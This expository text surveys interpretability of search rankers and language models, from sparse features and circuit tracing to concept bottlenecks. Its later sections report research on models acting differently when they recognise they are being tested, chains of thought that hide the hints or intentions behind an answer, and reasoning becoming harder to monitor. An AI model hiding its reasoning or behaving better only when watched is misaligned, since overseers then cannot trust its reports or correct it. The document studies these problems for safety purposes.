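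The stronger reason for keeping a readable formula secret is to prevent abuse. Suppose the content farm learns that the quality threshold is now 5 and that its article has a q of 4. Raising q to 6 would add 2.8 points, enough to overtake the guide again. Because the signal is monotonic, the farm also knows that a higher q can't lower the article's score. An engineer uses the same facts to fix the ranking. With an opaque ranker, the farm would have to experiment, and a change that helped one page might harm another.

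Disclosure carries less of this risk in lending. If Ben learns that his card balances counted against him and pays them down, he probably becomes a safer borrower. A content farm that buys links gets a higher score without improving its article. This is a difference of degree, because borrowers can also manipulate their scores, and websites may respond to a signal by improving their pages. Google has disclosed some signals to encourage such improvements. It told developers that pages designed for phones would rank higher in searches made on phones, and gave them a tool for making pages load faster.

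Competition is a weaker reason, because a rival may be able to copy a ranking without reading the formula. Nayak pointed out that a company could use distillation, training a neural network to imitate another system's outputs. He thought even hundreds of searches with their results would be enough to approximate some of Google's signals. Distillation also works on opaque systems, so making a ranker unreadable would not prevent this kind of copying.

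Manber conceded that obscurity is never the strongest protection and that complete secrecy was not ideal. A leak later revealed the names of many Google ranking components, but according to Kim, the documents did not include the details of the curves and thresholds. A content farm could therefore learn from the leak that a quality signal exists, but not how far its article is from the threshold.

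### Language models take a larger part

In January 2025 Nayak said that Google was rethinking its search system from the ground up and giving language models a larger role in finding, ranking and presenting results. One constraint was the computing time these models need. Google had already begun in 2024 to show AI Overviews, short answers written by a language model, on its results page. By September 2025 it had added AI Mode, where people asked longer questions than in ordinary search, as Mehta (2025) noted in *United States v. Google LLC*.

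The debugging screen in Nayak's demonstration compares links. A sentence in an AI Overview has no score added up from signals, so an engineer who finds a false sentence cannot look for a faulty threshold in the same way. Engineers can still examine how Google ranked the pages the model drew on, if a readable function ranked them.

For some of Google's products, that is no longer the case. The Gemini app, Google's chatbot, can look up web pages through a service called FastSearch, which relies mainly on RankEmbed. This network turns the search and each page into long lists of numbers. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products:

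score = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + … + sₙpₙ

Training has set the numbers in the sum, and no single entry represents links, words or quality, so the sum is harder for engineers to read than it looks. FastSearch is faster but less reliable than ordinary Google Search, and in September 2025 Google was not using it for its main results page.

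## Why large language models are opaque

Google could break DeepRank's score into parts because its engineers already had hand-made signals to match them with. A large language model, such as the ones behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, has no older readable version to compare it with. It writes text by predicting one word after another, using billions or even trillions of weights. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

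### Predicting the next word

Training starts with random weights and a huge collection of text. At each position in the text, the program does the following:

1. It turns every word so far into an activation, a list of several thousand numbers.
2. It passes these lists through dozens of layers. Each layer first moves information between words, through a mechanism called attention. It then runs every list through units like those in Bank B's network, which add their results to the list.
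3. From the last list, it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary.
4. It compares these probabilities with the word that actually comes next, and backpropagation adjusts all the weights slightly.

Training searches for the weights θ that minimise the average error over T words:

L(θ) = −(1/T) × Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next word wₜ, given all the earlier words. Suppose the text is "The capital of Texas is Austin" and the model assigns "Austin" a probability of 0.2. The error for that word is −log 0.2, or about 1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the error falls to about 0.69.

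The result is a model that continues any text in a likely way, which does not make it a good assistant. Developers therefore train it further on sample conversations and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole answers and a reward replaces the known next word. A common form of the objective, this time to be maximised, is

J(θ) = average of R(x, y) − β × D

x is the question, y is everything the model writes in reply, and R is the reward. D measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from where they were before this stage, and β sets the penalty for moving. For conversation, the reward usually comes from a second network that has learned which answers human raters prefer. For mathematics or programming, a checking program can award 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one.

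Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right six times, for an average reward of 0.75. In one widely used method, each correct attempt counts as +0.25 and each wrong one as −0.75. Training makes every word of the correct attempts, including any working before the answer, more likely and every word of the wrong ones less likely.

The weights affect L and J only through the probabilities the model assigns to words. Two sets of weights that produce the same probabilities therefore get the same score, even if an engineer could interpret only one of them. In 1986 Rumelhart and colleagues shrank their network's weights during training to make them easier to interpret. Developers of language models often shrink weights too, but they do it to improve the model's predictions.

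### The builders' aims

Vaswani and colleagues, a group working mainly at Google, introduced the network design behind these models, the transformer, in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). They wanted to improve machine translation and reduce training time, and mentioned as a side benefit that attention might make models more interpretable. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 to test whether a much larger model could do new tasks after seeing only a few examples. They acknowledged as a limitation that GPT-3's decisions, like those of most deep learning systems, were not easily interpretable.

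These papers fail the first check on intent because neither group set out to build a model that explains itself. They don't support Beer's thesis either, because a group trying to build an unexplainable model would not have listed unexplainability as a limitation.

Dario Amodei co-wrote the GPT-3 paper and later co-founded Anthropic, which he runs. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he writes that people outside the field are right to be alarmed that developers do not understand their own creations. He quotes his co-founder Chris Olah, who says these systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the network's design, the type of data and the training method, and the internal mechanisms emerge from these choices. Amodei also says that how the models learn and operate is not optimised at all to be legible.

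Unlike most AI companies, Anthropic made interpretability research a central part of its work from the start. Most of this research examines models that are already trained, but the second check requires a design choice in the model itself. Some experiments have tested such choices. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes this research, lists one such experiment from 2022, in which a different activation function increased the share of units that match concepts people understand.

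### What companies keep back

Secrecy adds to the opacity. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of the model's size, hardware, data or training method, citing competition and safety. Most leading American AI companies also keep the weights of their best models secret, so outsiders can send the models questions but cannot examine their inner workings.

Open-weight models make it possible to separate the two causes of opacity, secrecy and training. Anyone can download Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model with about 32 billion weights, and inspect every one. Because the weights are public, whatever remains unreadable in them comes from training. But developers who publish weights often keep the training data secret, which makes it hard to tell where a particular behavior came from.

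Claims about what happens inside a model are also harder to check when its weights are withheld. Much of the best-known research on interpreting language models comes from Anthropic and concerns Claude. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot repeat one of its main experiments on the same system, because the model, its weights and the tools are all proprietary.

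### Five concepts in two units

Researchers first hoped that each unit in a network would stand for one concept, which would let them interpret the network one unit at a time. Some units seemed to work this way, but most responded to a mix of different things. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a unit in an image model that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

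The usual explanation is superposition. A network can represent more concepts, or features, than it has units by giving each concept a direction across several units instead of its own unit. The blog illustrates this with two units that represent five concepts. In the version below, the five directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon.

| Concept | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
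| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Apple | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Heart | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| River | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Tax | 0.31 | −0.95 |

A later layer checks for a concept by multiplying the two units' values by the numbers in that concept's row and adding the products. When the text is about a dog, the units hold (1, 0). The sum is then 1 for dog, 0.31 for apple and tax, and −0.81 for the other two. If the layer ignores sums below 0.4, only dog is left, which is the correct concept.

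If the text is about a dog and a heart, the two rows add up to (0.19, 0.59). The readings for dog and heart are then only 0.19 each, while the reading for apple is 0.62. The network therefore wrongly detects an apple and misses both the dog and the heart.

Such mistakes do little harm if dogs and hearts seldom appear together, and the network can represent five concepts with two units. A network with thousands of units can fit far more directions that hardly interfere with one another. Next-word training favors the extra concepts because they improve prediction. But a person who sees a value of 0.31 in the first unit cannot tell whether it means apple, tax or a weak activation of dog.

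### Sparse features

To undo the mixing, researchers train a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder. It tries to rebuild each activation h from a long list of possible directions dᵢ, using as few as it can, by minimising

‖h − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ × Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The numbers fᵢ, which cannot be negative, give the strength of each feature, and the second term penalizes using them. Researchers then collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly, and they or another language model work out what those texts have in common.

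The pentagon shows a limit of the method. The activation (0.19, 0.59) equals both dog plus heart and 0.62 times apple. The penalty is 2λ for the first description and 0.62λ for the second, so the autoencoder would represent the activation as apple. No other method could do better from these two numbers alone, because both cases produce the same numbers.

In larger networks, the method found features that people could name. Amodei reports more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, including one for hedging or hesitating. When Anthropic strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, which is good evidence that the feature affects the output. Amodei estimates that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so 30 million would be about 3% of them.

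Enthusiasm then cooled. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that different teams mapped the same model and got different features, and that features with clear labels turned out to be vague. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no obvious connection to God. The features generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as detecting lies.

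### Were the units readable all along?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped spread the idea of superposition, said that it was mostly wrong. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers had poor tools and gave up too early. When he looked again at the famous unit for cats and cars, he found that it responded to V shapes, which appear in both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. He argues that a unit starts with one job and then takes on related ones. For example, one unit in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself".

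In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the units in GPT-2 XL. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 units in the same model, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard for "one meaning" has become looser, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of the "neuron poles" (the positive or negative sides of a unit's activity) in Qwen3-32B, a newer model, have one main job. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *I Can See Everything* that this estimate is not comparable with the 1.7% figure.

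Other work supports a weaker form of the claim. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a single unit rarely adds two unrelated concepts to a model's activations at once. When they used single units to detect harmful text, the units generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

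If Cammarata is right, language models are less tangled than the pentagon suggests. They would still be black boxes in the sense that matters to Ana, because an answer comes from a great many units acting together. Nanda objects that understanding part of what a unit does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. A unit for pointed objects may do something quite different in combination with another unit. The pneumonia researchers withheld their network because of a similar worry.

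### Tracing a single answer

Features show which concepts are active, but not how the model gets from a question to its answer. Anthropic developed circuit tracing to show this by linking features into chains of cause and effect. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives the example of asking Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The features for Dallas activated a feature for Texas, which combined with the idea of a capital to produce "Austin", so the model was not simply recalling a memorised answer.

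The researchers then replaced the Texas features with the California ones, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than a saliency map gives, because it confirms that the model uses the intermediate step.

In a second experiment, Claude completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, although the researchers had expected it to find the rhyme only at the end of the line. When they suppressed these features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

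Outsiders have had trouble confirming that other models plan rhymes this way. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) looked for the same mechanism in four small open models. One test replaced the activation at a poem's line break with the activation from a poem with a different rhyme. If the plan were stored there, the rhyme should have changed. It changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the swap. The models had at most 2.6 billion weights, so the mechanism may exist only in larger ones. Anthropic found similar evidence in the larger Claude Opus 4.6, although its attempts to change the rhyme succeeded only about half the time.

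Circuit tracing is also slow and incomplete. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it showed might be produced by the tool and not reflect the model. A person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words, so a lender could not use the method to explain refusals to thousands of applicants.

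### From full explanation to translation

In his 2025 essay, Amodei compared the goal of interpretability to a brain scan that would reveal most of a model's faults, such as a tendency to deceive. He expected interpretability to reach that point within five to ten years, but feared that very powerful AI would arrive first. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

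By December 2026 the company's interpretability team had changed its approach. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim to fully understand how networks work by breaking them into readable components. This has proved difficult, and the team now prioritizes research that can help with safety within about 18 months. The change is compatible with the 2027 goal, since researchers can detect many faults without explaining the whole model. A team at Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems.

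One of the tools that Lindsey considers promising translates a model's activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it in English. The second is trained to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Both copies receive a higher reward when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original.

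If the description left out everything important, the second copy could not rebuild the activation. In the finished systems, the reconstruction accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, so some information was still missing. The reward did not require the description to be true or even readable. To get readable English, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of text and then penalised the first copy for writing too differently from how it had before.

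The tool has already helped researchers find faults. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

The descriptions can also contain false details. For instance, when a text mentioned a historical dynasty, a description might name a king who did not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur over several words and check them with other methods. The descriptions are post hoc explanations from a model that is itself opaque, and their faithfulness varies. Lindsey writes that Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools on models in use, but that the tools are not yet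 reliable enough to be the main defence.

Examining a model's internal activity is most useful when its written output leaves something out. Anthropic's usual tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says this was because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted the activity associated with being tested, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. For Claude Opus 4.6, The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the translated activations showed signs of recognising a test in more than 5% of cases in 10 of 16 evaluations. In most of them, the model hardly ever mentioned this in its written reasoning.

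### How Claude says it adds

The easiest way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask for one. The model will nearly always give a fluent answer, but that answer may not accurately describe how it produced its output.

Anthropic used circuit tracing to see how Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path estimates the sum while another computes its last digit. The last digit must be 5, because 6 + 9 = 15, so if the first path puts the sum between 88 and 97, the answer can only be 95.

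When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating human explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing the sum. Next-word training rewards both skills, but does not reward the model for making its explanation match the method it used.

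Unlike MYCIN, Claude has no record of its steps to consult. It produces its explanation as it produces any other text, by predicting likely words, and a person would probably describe the method taught in school.

### Reasoning in writing

Since 2024, developers have trained models to write out a chain of thought, the working that comes before an answer. This seems to be a better source of reasons than an explanation given afterwards, because the working is part of the model's input when it produces the answer.

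A model's written working should contain real information because the model needs it to solve some problems. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of steps in a row before it has to produce a word. If a problem needs more steps, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back in, using the text as working memory. The text is in ordinary language because the model first learned from text that people wrote.

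In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how complete models' chains of thought are. They asked models each multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint about the answer and once with one. If a model chose C at first but switched to A when the prompt mentioned that a professor favoured A, the hint had probably influenced its answer. The researchers then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint.

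Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. One kind was a statement in the prompt that the model had obtained the answer through unauthorised access, which Claude mentioned 41% of the time and R1 19%. Both models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. More reinforcement learning for correct answers raised the rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

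These figures show that a chain of thought can leave out the deciding factor, so it is not a reliable list of reasons. But the hints were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down. The evaluation group METR later ran a similar test in 2025 with hints that took some work to decipher, and the chains nearly always showed the model using them. A chain of thought is therefore better evidence about long calculations than about small influences on a decision. If a language model refused Ana a loan because of her postcode, its chain of thought might not mention the postcode.

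Circuit tracing can sometimes show whether a model's written reasoning matches the computation it performed. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers found features for the intermediate step Claude had written down, the square root of 64. When Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. When given a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint to produce steps that led to that answer.

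### Keeping the chain of thought readable

In July 2025, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues from several AI companies and research groups argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that readable reasoning gives people a chance to catch a model's harmful plans before it acts. They called this opportunity fragile because it is a by-product of how developers currently train models. Longer reinforcement learning could move the reasoning away from ordinary language, since the reward depends only on the result. Developers might also reward reasoning that looks good, which would teach models to write acceptable reasoning regardless of how they reached the answer. Future models might reason in lists of numbers without writing down any steps.

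There are signs of the first of these changes. According to The Decoder, OpenAI and the research group Apollo found that some OpenAI models used words such as "marinade", "overshadow" and "watchers" far too often in their reasoning, with meanings that were hard to work out.

Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Although neither finding repeats the hint test, both suggest that the models' written reasoning now shows less of what they do. Britain's AI Security Institute warns more generally, in its *Technical primer* (2026), that some of the most useful ways of monitoring AI could get worse as AI develops.

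Developers have tried to keep models' chains of thought monitorable mainly by not training them directly. When OpenAI researchers penalised a model in 2025 for stating bad intentions in its reasoning, it often kept misbehaving but stopped stating those intentions. They recommended that developers avoid applying strong pressure of this kind to the chain of thought, even if the model then performs somewhat worse. In December 2025 OpenAI also published a set of tests for monitorability and found that models are usually easier to monitor when they reason for longer. A smaller model given more time to reason can sometimes match a larger one and be easier to monitor, although it uses more computation.

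DeepSeek did the opposite with R1, adding a reward for keeping to one language because an earlier version had mixed languages in its reasoning. DeepSeek reports that this made the model slightly less accurate but its text more readable. That satisfies the second check on intent and, in a small way, the third. But the reward applies to the wording, and a chain of thought entirely in English can still omit the professor's hint.

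Not training the chain of thought to be presentable also gives companies a reason to hide it. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a model-written summary instead of the raw chain of thought. OpenAI said the raw text could be useful for monitoring only if it was not trained to be presentable, and that it therefore did not want to show that text directly to users. It also cited competitive advantage. OpenAI's staff can read the raw text, but even that may omit the reason for an answer, and users see only a summary of it. DeepSeek, by contrast, published R1's weights and let users read its raw chain of thought.

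## Recent models built to be readable

Some researchers have changed the network itself so that part of its calculation uses concepts people have named, or passes through few enough connections for a person to trace. Keeping a chain of thought readable, by contrast, leaves the network that writes it as opaque as before.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model works in two steps. A network g turns the input x into scores for concepts that people have named, and a second model f computes the answer from those scores alone:

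answer = f(g(x))

By 2009, researchers had built models that first predicted attributes people could understand, then used them to classify an image, but ordinary networks soon overtook these early versions in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the idea with modern networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). In one task, their model sorted photographs of birds into 200 species. It first scored 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, then added up the scores using a separate set of weights for each species.

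Suppose there are only two species and three attributes, and training has produced these sums:

barn swallow = 2 × red throat + 2 × forked tail

tree swallow = 3 × white throat

In a photograph of a bird in the shade, the network gives 0.2 for red throat, 0.9 for forked tail and 0.8 for white throat. The barn swallow's total is 2 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.2 and the tree swallow's is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, so the model answers "tree swallow". A birdwatcher who can see that the throat is red changes the red throat score to 1 and the white throat score to 0. The totals become 3.8 and 0, and the model now correctly answers "barn swallow". With an ordinary network, the birdwatcher could correct only the final answer.

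Koh and colleagues compared an ordinary network with three versions of the bottleneck:

| Model | Photographs with the wrong species |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% |
| Bottleneck, both steps trained together | 19.9% |
| Bottleneck, second step trained on the true attributes | 24.0% |
| Bottleneck, second step trained on the network's attribute scores | 24.3% |

On their other task, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, the bottleneck model used ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, and was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network. Radiologists use these signs to decide the grade, so the concepts contain nearly everything the model needs. The 112 bird attributes were probably less complete.

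Koh and colleagues also tested corrections like the birdwatcher's. On the X-rays, replacing just two of the model's concept scores with the recorded values cut its typical error from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3. This was a simulation that took the true values from the dataset rather than from a doctor. The researchers noted that they would need careful studies with people to show that a radiologist and the model do better together.

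### Leakage

A bottleneck explains an answer only if each score means what its label says. But a score is a number with many possible values, so it can carry more than a yes or a no. Suppose two species of gull have exactly the same attributes, including grey wings. During training, the first step may come to give "grey wings" a score of 0.93 for one species and 0.97 for the other. The second step can then compute

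100 × (grey wings − 0.95)

which is −2 for the first gull and +2 for the second. The model separates the species correctly, but a user sees "grey wings" both times and cannot tell what made the difference. Researchers call this leakage.

Training both steps together encourages leakage, because it rewards any score that helps identify the species. Koh and colleagues saw a sign of this in an X-ray model they trained mainly for accurate grades. When they replaced its concept scores with the true values, its error rose slightly. The second step had apparently learned to use information in the scores other than the concepts.

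De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, cite other researchers' 2023 finding that accuracy stayed similar when random words replaced the concepts. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) tested classifiers trained only on the true attributes of the birds in the dataset that Koh and colleagues had used. These classifiers named the right species about 37% of the time, whereas papers on bottleneck models typically report more than 70%.

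Leakage in the 2020 models may not account for all of that gap. Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same attributes, which makes the attributes better clues to the species. But if a branch hides a bird's belly, the network can get the belly's colour right only by working out the species from other parts of the picture and inferring the colour from that. It would then be using the species to predict the attribute, although the attribute is supposed to explain how it identified the species.

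*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that the standard design has no mechanism to keep other information out of the concept scores, and proposes one. An extra training term rewards scores that a program could predict from the true concept alone. Both gulls have grey wings, so this term would penalize the difference between their scores of 0.93 and 0.97.

### Concepts taken from a trained network

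The method that De Santis and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) addresses a different weakness, the choice of concepts. Experts or language models usually pick the list in advance, and it may leave out what the task requires. The MIT method takes its concepts from an ordinary image network that has already learned the task:

1. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that researchers also use on language models, splits the network's activity into separate features.
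2. GPT-4.1 receives ten images that activate a feature strongly and ten that do not, and proposes a name for the feature. It may not use the name of a species or disease.
3. GPT-4.1 then marks whether the named concept is present in up to 1,000 images.
4. The researchers train a new layer to recognise the concepts from these marks, and a weighted sum to turn its scores into an answer.

The third step is there because a feature's name is only a guess about what it detects. If the researchers had used the features directly, a name might have been wrong without anyone noticing. Training a new layer on images marked for "clustered brown dots" at least ties the score to that description.

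MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* says that the model may use only five concepts for each prediction, to limit leakage. This also keeps the explanation short. When a model adds up hundreds of small contributions, the few a user sees at the top of the list may matter less than the rest combined.

The method was more accurate than earlier concept bottlenecks on tasks such as identifying birds and skin lesions. De Santis told MIT News that black boxes still outperform it and that leakage remains a problem. The readable part also depends on two opaque models, the original network that still processes the image and a large language model that labeled which images show each concept.

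### The car that displays its reasons

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, published in September 2026 by Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues from MIT and the self-driving car company Motional, describes a system that displays possible reasons for a car's behavior while the car is moving. The system is called the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net. When Dean Pomerleau's driving network swerved at a bridge in 1991, he needed a series of laboratory tests to find out why.

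Motional's experimental planner uses a neural network to score 146 possible paths at a time by how closely each resembles what a human driver would do, and the car follows the path with the highest score. CW-Net replaces the last layer of this network with two others. The first scores eight or ten concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", and the second computes the path's score from these concepts alone. The researchers left the rest of the network unchanged and trained the new layers to recognise the concepts and choose the same paths as before. In simulations, the car drove as well as with the original planner, differing by less than 1% on every measure.

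Tomov (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, a post for Motional, that if the car brakes, a concept triggered the braking. That claim fits the main design, but it fits only one of the three incidents the researchers studied on a private track.

In one incident, a self-driving car kept stopping beside a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the display showed a high score for "approaching stopped vehicle". The researchers removed the cone, and the car stopped in the same place with nearly the same scores.

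In another incident, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pickup zone. The driver blamed the zone, but the display showed "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles, it set off again. The display was useful, but the researchers had used an alternative version of CW-Net in which the concept layer runs alongside the original last layer, so the concept layer's scores had no influence on the car's decision.

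In the third incident, which involved a cyclist, the car stopped safely every time, but the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The researchers later found that nobody had set up the planner to receive data about cyclists. The planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate emergency system had applied the brakes, so no concept caused the stops. The low score was still a valuable warning, and the driver had responded to it by starting the tests at lower speeds.

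Even in the main design, a score can cause a decision without measuring the concept it is named after. On average across the concepts, CW-Net detected 77% of real cases, but only 23% of its detections were correct. If the scores carried only the named concepts, the planner would rank two paths equally if both were "slow", "straight" and "close to another vehicle". It is hard to see how it could then choose among 146 paths as well as the original planner did, so the scores probably carry other information too. The test with the cone ruled out the driver's explanation, and the design guarantees that the planner's choice depended on the concept scores. Neither confirms the researchers' belief that the planner had mistaken something for a stopped vehicle.

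Kenny and colleagues did more than most builders to meet the fourth check on intent, which is whether explanations serve their readers. They showed recordings of the three incidents to nine Motional employees and 30 members of the public, first without the display and then with it. After seeing the display, eight of the employees and 27 of the members of the public had a better idea of why the car had acted as it did.

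In a larger study, 100 people watched recordings from public roads in Las Vegas. Some saw the concepts, and the others saw figures about the car's motion, so that both groups had something extra to read. When the car's behaviour was surprising, the people who saw the concepts were better at identifying what the planner was responding to and at predicting what it would do if the situation changed. The improvement in prediction was about 0.6 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. When the car behaved as expected, seeing the concepts made no reliable difference. A person was driving during these recordings while CW-Net ran in the background, so its concepts have not yet controlled a car in public traffic.

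### Language models with fewer connections

Ten concepts cover only part of driving, and nobody could list by hand everything a language model needs to represent. Early attempts at readable language models therefore did not name the concepts in advance and instead tried to make the network's units easier to interpret.

Anthropic's attempt in 2022 used an activation function called the softmax linear unit. Instead of setting negative sums to zero, the unit multiplies its sum xᵢ by a share that depends on all the units in the layer:

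output = xᵢ × e^(xᵢ) ÷ (e^(x₁) + … + e^(xₙ))

If three units have sums of 4, 1 and 1, their outputs are about 3.64, 0.05 and 0.05. If all three have a sum of 2, each output is only 0.67. A concept that activates one unit strongly keeps most of its strength, while a concept spread evenly over several units loses most of it. Training therefore favors giving a concept its own unit over superposition. The share of readable units did rise, but units can still mix concepts because the function only discourages it.

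In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the connections inside small language models trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. They tightened this limit gradually, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each unit could then receive input from only a few places, which made it harder to spread a concept across many units.

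To test readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they froze as many parts of the network as possible at their average values, looking for the smallest circuit that could still perform the task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the text is about to end, an attention mechanism uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. The circuit did the task almost perfectly with the rest of the network frozen. When the researchers disabled only circuits of this kind, performance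 on the tasks collapsed.

The researchers understood a second circuit well enough to predict a mistake that nobody had yet seen. The model had to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list was inside another list. It measured depth by averaging the number of opening brackets over all the text so far. Suppose it writes two brackets whenever the average is above 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten symbols has an average of 0.2, so the model gets it right. If the same list runs to 40 symbols, the average falls to 0.05 and the model closes it with only one bracket. Long lists did cause this error, even in ordinary models of similar ability.

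These examples are favourable, though. Gao and colleagues fully analysed only three tasks, which they chose because the circuits looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. In the more complex circuits, some concepts were still spread over several units. Circuit size is also an indirect measure of readability, and the people who read the circuits were the researchers themselves.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in such models could be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in an ordinary model with 70 million weights.

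Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Larger sparse models gave a better balance between ability and readability, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs, an AI company, went back to named concepts and used software to compile the list. Julius Adebayo, one of its researchers, had shown in 2018 that some popular heat maps barely depended on the network they were meant to explain. In February 2026, the company released a language model with eight billion weights. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents it as the first language model that can trace any word it writes to the prompt, to concepts people understand and to its training data.

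*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company made the model. A program extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. A second program labelled over a trillion tokens of text with these concepts. The model learned to predict hidden words in a text and to recognise the labelled concepts at the same time.

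The concepts enter the calculation just before the output. The model's score for each possible word is a sum:

score = contributions of named concepts + contribution of unnamed concepts + remainder

The model includes unnamed concepts because no list can cover everything in a text. Suppose the score for the word "loan" is 5.0, with 3.0 from a concept for banking, 0.8 from one for contracts, 0.9 from unnamed concepts and a remainder of 0.3. Removing the banking concept lowers the score to 2.0, and another word may then score higher. This lets a user change what the model writes without retraining it.

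These contributions add up exactly to the score, like the terms of an additive model, so they are not a post hoc explanation. But the model computes them only after an ordinary transformer has processed the text. They can show that the concept "banking" contributed 3.0 to the score for "loan", but not why the transformer activated that concept so strongly. If Bank B used such a model to assess Ana's application, she might learn that a concept called "financial risk" had counted against her, but not which fact about her had activated it. Tracing the output to words in the prompt might help identify that fact. The named concepts can also leak, as in any bottleneck.

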